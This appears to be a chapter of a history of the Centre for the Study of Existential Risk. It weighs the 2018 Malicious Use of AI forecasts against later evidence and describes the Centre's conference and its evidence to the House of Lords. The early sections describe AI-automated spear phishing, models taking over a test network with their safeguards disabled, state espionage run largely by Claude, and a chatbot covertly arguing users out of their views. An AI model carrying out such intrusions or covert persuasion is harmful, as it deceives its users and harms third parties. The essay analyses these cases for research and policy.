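The Malicious Use report's main example, automated tailored phishing, has held up well in tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of message on a total of 101 people. About 54% clicked the link in messages that AI had researched and written without human help. The rate was the same for messages by human experts and 12% for generic messages. The study compared AI directly with human work, which the ZeroFOX experiment of 2016 did not, but its sample was also small and it also counted only clicks. The capability had arrived by 2024 at the latest, not far outside the report's five-year horizon. The test does not show how much money criminals have made from it.

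Automated hacking took longer, then improved very quickly. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

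In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, and the models did original security research to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the attacker: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, $168 is very little for work that once needed a skilled team, and Brundage and colleagues had expected this kind of fall in the cost of an attack.

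The clearest case of harm outside tests is described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Others could not see most of Anthropic's evidence, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing misuse of its own product. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had forecast in 2018 that attacks using machine learning would appear soon, if they had not already. Attacks in which AI does most of the work did appear, but later than that forecast suggested.

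Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Brundage and colleagues had suggested nearly the same approach to openness in 2018, for research on AI hacking tools. One of those colleagues was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive. The group also correctly predicted that developers would increasingly limit access to powerful AI. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It remains unclear whether defenders' two-month head start is enough to repair the world's software before attackers have similar tools.

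### Drones and robots

The evidence on physical attacks is thinner. Belfield mentioned two early incidents. In one, Venezuela's government claimed that someone had tried to assassinate its president with drones, though Belfield thought the claim was most likely propaganda. In the other, police at Gatwick airport, near London, failed for several days to deal with a remote-controlled drone. The Gatwick incident supported the prediction that defence would lag behind attack, but it did not involve AI.

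The most striking recent case came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. Brundage and colleagues had expected cheap drones to have the advantage mainly outside well-guarded places such as military bases, so they underestimated this part of the problem. The attack fits their argument about labour less well, because President Zelensky said that each of the 117 drones had its own pilot. The security service added that some drones that lost their signal used AI to complete their missions along planned routes, so the software assisted the pilots without replacing them.

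We can also infer little about what a terrorist or a criminal could do from what an intelligence service does with a wartime budget. Cheap armed drones did spread, as the report forecast, though this had begun before 2018 and did not depend on AI. It is still unclear whether the report was right that AI would let one person direct many drones, or send a robot to find and kill a particular victim. Brundage's own doubts about how well physical attacks scale look sound so far.

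### Propaganda and surveillance

States use AI for propaganda. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

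The forecast that propagandists would adopt AI therefore came true. But the campaigns got furthest with old methods, such as using a front organisation and relying on editors who did not check who their contributors were, so Malik's emphasis on social causes looks justified. OpenAI could see what the operators typed into its product and could count articles, but it could not tell from either whether any readers changed their minds.

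In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Brundage and colleagues had feared messages that would reach each person at precisely the right moment. The slow, hidden persuasion tested in the experiment looks weak, and anyone using it would first have to control a chatbot that people consulted for weeks. Open persuasion was much more effective, but it requires people to be willing to have the conversation. The experiment covered one policy, so the size of the danger to elections remains unclear.

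It is even harder to tell whether AI has made surveillance cheaper for authoritarian governments, as the authors expected. Belfield wrote in 2019 that repressive governments were using advanced data analysis to profile dissidents, but he gave no cases or figures. Testing the prediction would require knowing how much a government spends on watching each citizen and how many people it arrests because a computer flagged them. Governments that do this have good reason to keep those numbers secret.

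## The April conference and evidence to Parliament

The Centre invited about eighty people to its second international conference, held on 17 and 18 April 2018. One of the main subjects was how little evidence researchers have to check their claims against when they study events that have rarely or never happened. The day before the conference opened, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report. The Centre's researchers had sent the committee written evidence and met some of its members.

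### A conference about method

The first conference, in 2016, lasted three days. According to *CCCR 2016*, CSER gave one day each to AI, environmental damage and bioengineering, and asked where researchers should direct their efforts. In 2018 it organised the programme around four difficulties these fields share: evaluation and impact, evidence, scope and focus, and communication. CSER wrote that the new conference built on recommendations from the first. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for it as part of the project on extreme technological risks, and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation contributed to the workshops.

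The participants met at Jesus College, Cambridge, where they heard talks in the mornings and chose between two workshops each afternoon. Many came from outside the field, including engineers, lawyers, geographers and disaster specialists. The Centre wanted Stefan Hochrainer-Stigler, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, for his knowledge of evaluation. IIASA's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) 2018* (2018) explained that few of the difficulties facing existential risk researchers are unique to their field, so they could learn from other fields.

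CSER's *Lecture Videos from Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* lists eleven recorded talks. Matthew Rendall discussed discounting, the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Tamsin Edwards spoke about Antarctic ice and rising seas. Karin Kuhlemann contrasted "sexy" risks, such as climate change, with unsexy ones, such as overpopulation and the disappearance of insects. None of the talks has AI in its title, though Andrew Maynard's talk on creativity drew on the film *Ex Machina*.

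Seth Baum's talk dealt most directly with the shortage of evidence. According to the abstract in CSER's *Making the Most of Limited Evidence In Global Catastrophic Risk Analysis* (2018), Baum recommended theories designed for "zero-fail data", meaning records in which the failure has never occurred. Nuclear war was one of the examples. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, *p*. The chance of having none in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018 is then (1 − *p*)^73. If *p* were 4%, this would be only about 5%, so the real figure for *p* is probably lower. But if *p* were 1%, the chance would be 48%, and if *p* were 0.1%, it would be 93%. Going 73 years without a nuclear war is therefore weak evidence about whether the annual risk is 1% or a tenth of that.

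Baum also suggested starting from what a decision-maker needs to know, because many decisions do not require a detailed calculation of risk. A government might well take the same precautions against nuclear war whether the risk was 0.1% or 1% a year, though the tenfold difference would matter if the precautions were expensive.

Small probabilities are also hard to explain. Alexandra Freeman, of the Winton Centre, suggested a "risk ladder", which places a rare event beside more familiar ones so that people can compare them. According to the abstract in CSER's *Communicating (Existential) Risks Responsibly* (2018), the Winton Centre was only beginning to study whether this works.

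Beard and Rhodes, who wrote the conference report with help from colleagues, concluded that the event had let researchers work on practical problems and recognise what they were already doing well. They also concluded that it had strengthened researchers' connections with other disciplines that could contribute to a developing "science" of existential risk. Beard and Rhodes were assessing a research community to which they belonged, and their conclusions do not measure the size of any particular risk. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* lists the conference report among its publications since September 2019, so it came out at least 17 months after the event.

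### What the Centre told the committee

The House of Lords appointed the AI committee in June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones chaired the thirteen-member committee. He later told the House that it had received about 225 written submissions and held 22 sessions with witnesses over nine months (Hansard, 2018).

The Centre's submission dates from October 2017. In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Beard (2017) named Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Belfield as contributors, along with Martina Kunz of CFI and Andrew Ware of the University of New Hampshire. All four Centre researchers who co-wrote the Malicious Use report therefore worked on the evidence while that report was still in preparation.

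The submission had three parts, each of which addressed questions from the committee:

- **Who gains from AI.** Beard argued that the committee should care about how society distributes the benefits as well as how large they are.
- **Catastrophic risk.** The committee had asked about the ethical implications of AI. Beard used this question to discuss how future advances might lead to catastrophe.
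- **What government should do.** Beard considered how governments might reduce the risks, and warned that intervention could also make them worse.

The last point resembles the worry at the Oxford workshop that officials who did not understand the technology would write bad rules. Beard's summary does not mention criminals or other malicious users, although they were the main subject of the group's other work at the time.

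CFI sent its own evidence. According to CSER, Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, wrote most of it, with help from staff at both centres. The committee's witness list includes two further joint submissions from the centres. Their high reference numbers suggest they arrived late in the inquiry. The list shows only written evidence from CSER, whereas Bostrom of FHI answered questions in person at the first session.

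### The peers visit Cambridge

Six members of the committee, including Clement-Jones, spent 16 November 2017 in Cambridge. They visited Microsoft's research laboratory, two AI start-ups and finally CFI, where Price described the centre's work. Researchers then gave presentations on trustworthy AI, stories about AI, "bad actors", and kinds of intelligence.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Kunz gave the presentation on bad actors. The committee's note describes all three as members of the Centre, although the Centre's page places Kunz at CFI. They said that AI could let hackers personalise attacks on a much greater scale, and that researchers should think about harmful uses of their work as well as the intended ones. They also warned of an arms race, or even a new Cold War, over AI. They wanted countries to collaborate instead of competing but were not optimistic about international restrictions.

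The argument about personalised attacks became the main example in the Malicious Use report three months later. Nearly half the committee had heard it from one of the report's lead authors before publication. The written evidence was one of more than two hundred submissions, so the visit was probably the Centre's best opportunity to influence the inquiry.

### Misuse in the committee's report

The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) contains 74 recommendations, most of them about data, skills, business and ethics. Paragraphs 319 to 333 deal with criminal misuse. They begin with the concern that AI could "super-charge" ordinary cyberattacks, and then turn to FHI's written evidence on automated spear phishing.

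The committee also discussed ways to deceive AI systems. Lyndon Drake, a clergyman who sent written evidence, suggested that someone might crash a self-driving car by showing it a printed picture. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, thought it "inevitable" that attackers would start to use AI. The peers were less sure about the practical danger of deceptive images. Most known examples worked only from a particular angle and failed if someone rotated the image or zoomed in, though recent experiments had produced more reliable ones.

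The committee was less careful with a poll from the Black Hat security conference. It wrote that 62% of respondents believed hackers were already using machine learning. Brundage and colleagues had reported that 62% expected AI attacks within the coming year. Both were probably using the same poll, in which case one of them misreported it. The committee's version makes the threat look more immediate.

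According to the committee, researchers from CFI suggested that around 1% of AI research "regarding applications with a high risk of misuse" should stay unpublished, because the risks outweighed the benefits. This could mean that about 1% of all AI research is too dangerous to publish, or that about 1% of the research on high-risk applications is, in which case most of the high-risk work would be published. The committee gave no basis for the figure. Either way, the proposal is more definite than anything in the Malicious Use report, which presented limits on publication as a question for further study.

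It is also unclear who made the suggestion, but it most likely came from Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Kunz, though somebody else at CFI could have made it in discussion. The committee's note of the visit does not mention the 1% figure, but the three gave the only presentation on misuse that day. The paragraph containing the suggestion also includes a complaint that AI researchers are often naive about how others might apply their work, which is close to what the three had told the peers.

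The committee put the idea to two experts. Mark Briers, of the Alan Turing Institute, agreed that researchers have a duty to prevent obvious misuse, but preferred "principles and guidelines, as opposed to definitive rules". He pointed out that 3D printing can produce illegal firearms as well as important medical advances. Chris Hankin, of Imperial College London, agreed with him and cited "bug bounties", the rewards that software companies pay to people who report security flaws privately.

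Hankin's example supports delaying publication better than it supports permanent secrecy. Once a company has repaired a flaw, publishing the details does little harm. A method for imitating someone's voice is different, because nobody can fix people's tendency to be deceived by it.

Instead of adopting the 1% proposal, the committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI research only if applicants show that they understand how others might misuse it and explain what they will do to prevent this. Such a rule would make researchers think about misuse before they begin, without requiring anyone to suppress a result. But the consequences of a project are hardest to foresee at the beginning. The rule also would not cover companies that pay for their own research, so it would not have affected OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 the following year.

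A second recommendation concerned data sabotage, which includes data poisoning and the destruction of data. The peers were surprised that the Cabinet Office's interim cybersecurity strategy discussed the opportunities of AI but not its risks, and asked for the final version to cover both. Avin briefed the Cabinet Office on the Malicious Use report the same year.

### Traces of the Centre's work

The chapter that contains these paragraphs cites neither the Centre's written evidence nor the Malicious Use report. The committee cited the report elsewhere, in a footnote to its opening pages, which describe an ordinary day in a life full of AI. Someone receives an email, apparently from their partner, asking for their bank login details, and wonders how the spammers imitated the partner's style so well. In the footnote, the committee refers to the report's warning about automated spear phishing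 and lists the Centre among the report's publishers.

The committee says it consulted the Malicious Use report on 1 March 2018. The House ordered the committee's own report to be printed on 13 March, so the Malicious Use report came too late to have had much effect on the inquiry. The visit to Cambridge is more likely to have influenced it. The committee used "super-charge" both in its note of the bad actors presentation and at the start of the paragraphs on misuse, though this could be a habit of whoever drafted the two passages. FHI had also supplied a written version of the argument about tailored fraud, so the committee could have reached the same conclusions without the Centre.

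The Centre's warning about catastrophic risk had less influence. The committee mentioned machines that far surpass human abilities, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Clement-Jones later told the House that the members were "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk" and believed that the risks of AI were avoidable or manageable. The committee also took up inequality, the subject of Beard's first part, but so many witnesses wrote to it about the social effects of AI that this is weak evidence of the Centre's influence.

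### The government's reply and the Lords debate

The government replied in June. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) presented AI mainly as a way to improve productivity and public services. The only risks mentioned in its introduction were those of combining and sharing data. To manage these, the government planned to create "data trusts", in which organisations share data under agreed rights and responsibilities. Three new bodies, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, would help develop the trusts. The committee had also wanted that centre to advise researchers about misuse. On transparency, the government warned that too much emphasis on explaining algorithms might deter development.

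When the House of Lords debated the committee's report on 19 November 2018, Clement-Jones called the government's response "a mixed scorecard". He welcomed its commitment to an ethical approach and the appointment of a chair for the data ethics centre, but criticised the Ministry of Defence for keeping a definition of autonomous weapons that no other country used. He did not list the proposed condition on research grants as either a success or a disappointment.

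Rees, a member of the House, spoke in the same debate. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, Rees (2018) described the Malicious Use report as partly the work of "my colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford". He summarised its concerns about digital, physical and political attacks, and added that the contest between cybercriminals and defenders would become "still more expensive and vexatious".

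The summary was fair, but it took up one paragraph of a long speech. Rees left out the Malicious Use report's recommendations and did not ask the government to act on the report. He spent more time on employment and on care for the old and the sick. He asked the minister only one question, which was whether the earnings of robots could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare, with enough carers for everyone who needed one. He also contrasted the growing confidence of staff at the AI company DeepMind about the future of AI with the scepticism of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but did not take a side.

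### The all-party group for future generations

The Centre also helped to create a more permanent forum in Parliament, the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. APPGs are informal groups of members of both Houses who share an interest in a subject, and they have no formal powers. The group grew out of a 2017 paper for the Centre by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan on how British policy-making could represent people not yet born. According to *All parties for tomorrow* (2018), an article from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, the paper went beyond the usual environmental concerns to include pandemics, AI and geoengineering. The three researchers made seven recommendations, of which an APPG was the first and one of the easiest. They also wanted all legislation to include an assessment of long-term risks.

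Cambridge students set up the group in October 2017 with the Centre's support, according to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021). FDSD dates the launch to January 2018, probably because the group began its public activities then. Daniel Zeichner, the MP for Cambridge, chaired it, and its secretariat worked from the Centre.

By October 2018 the group had held two events in Parliament, as CSER told its management board. One was about "black sky" risks, which are long and widespread failures of the electricity supply and other infrastructure. Toby Harris, a Labour peer who worked on the resilience of the electricity system, was the main speaker, and Beard and Julius Weitzdörfer spoke for the Centre. The other event asked how to make AI safe for humans. Its speakers were Avin, Bostrom, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, a former deputy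 chief technology officer at the White House. A third event, on pandemics, followed in November 2018. (The Centre's report of spring 2019 gives the date as November 2019, which must be a mistake.)

The group remained small while students and volunteers ran it. It had 23 members when paid staff took over in March 2019, and 108 by June 2021. Brian and Hilton, who worked for the group, credited it with helping to bring about a new select committee, but acknowledged that it is very difficult to show who caused a policy change. Most of the group's growth, and the successes they claimed for it, came after 2018 and depended on full-time staff.

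The Centre's October report to its board also covers meetings with civil servants and work with the United Nations, but lists no evidence to any other parliamentary committee. Beard gave evidence to a later House of Lords inquiry into risk assessment and risk planning, on the same panel as Cave of CFI.
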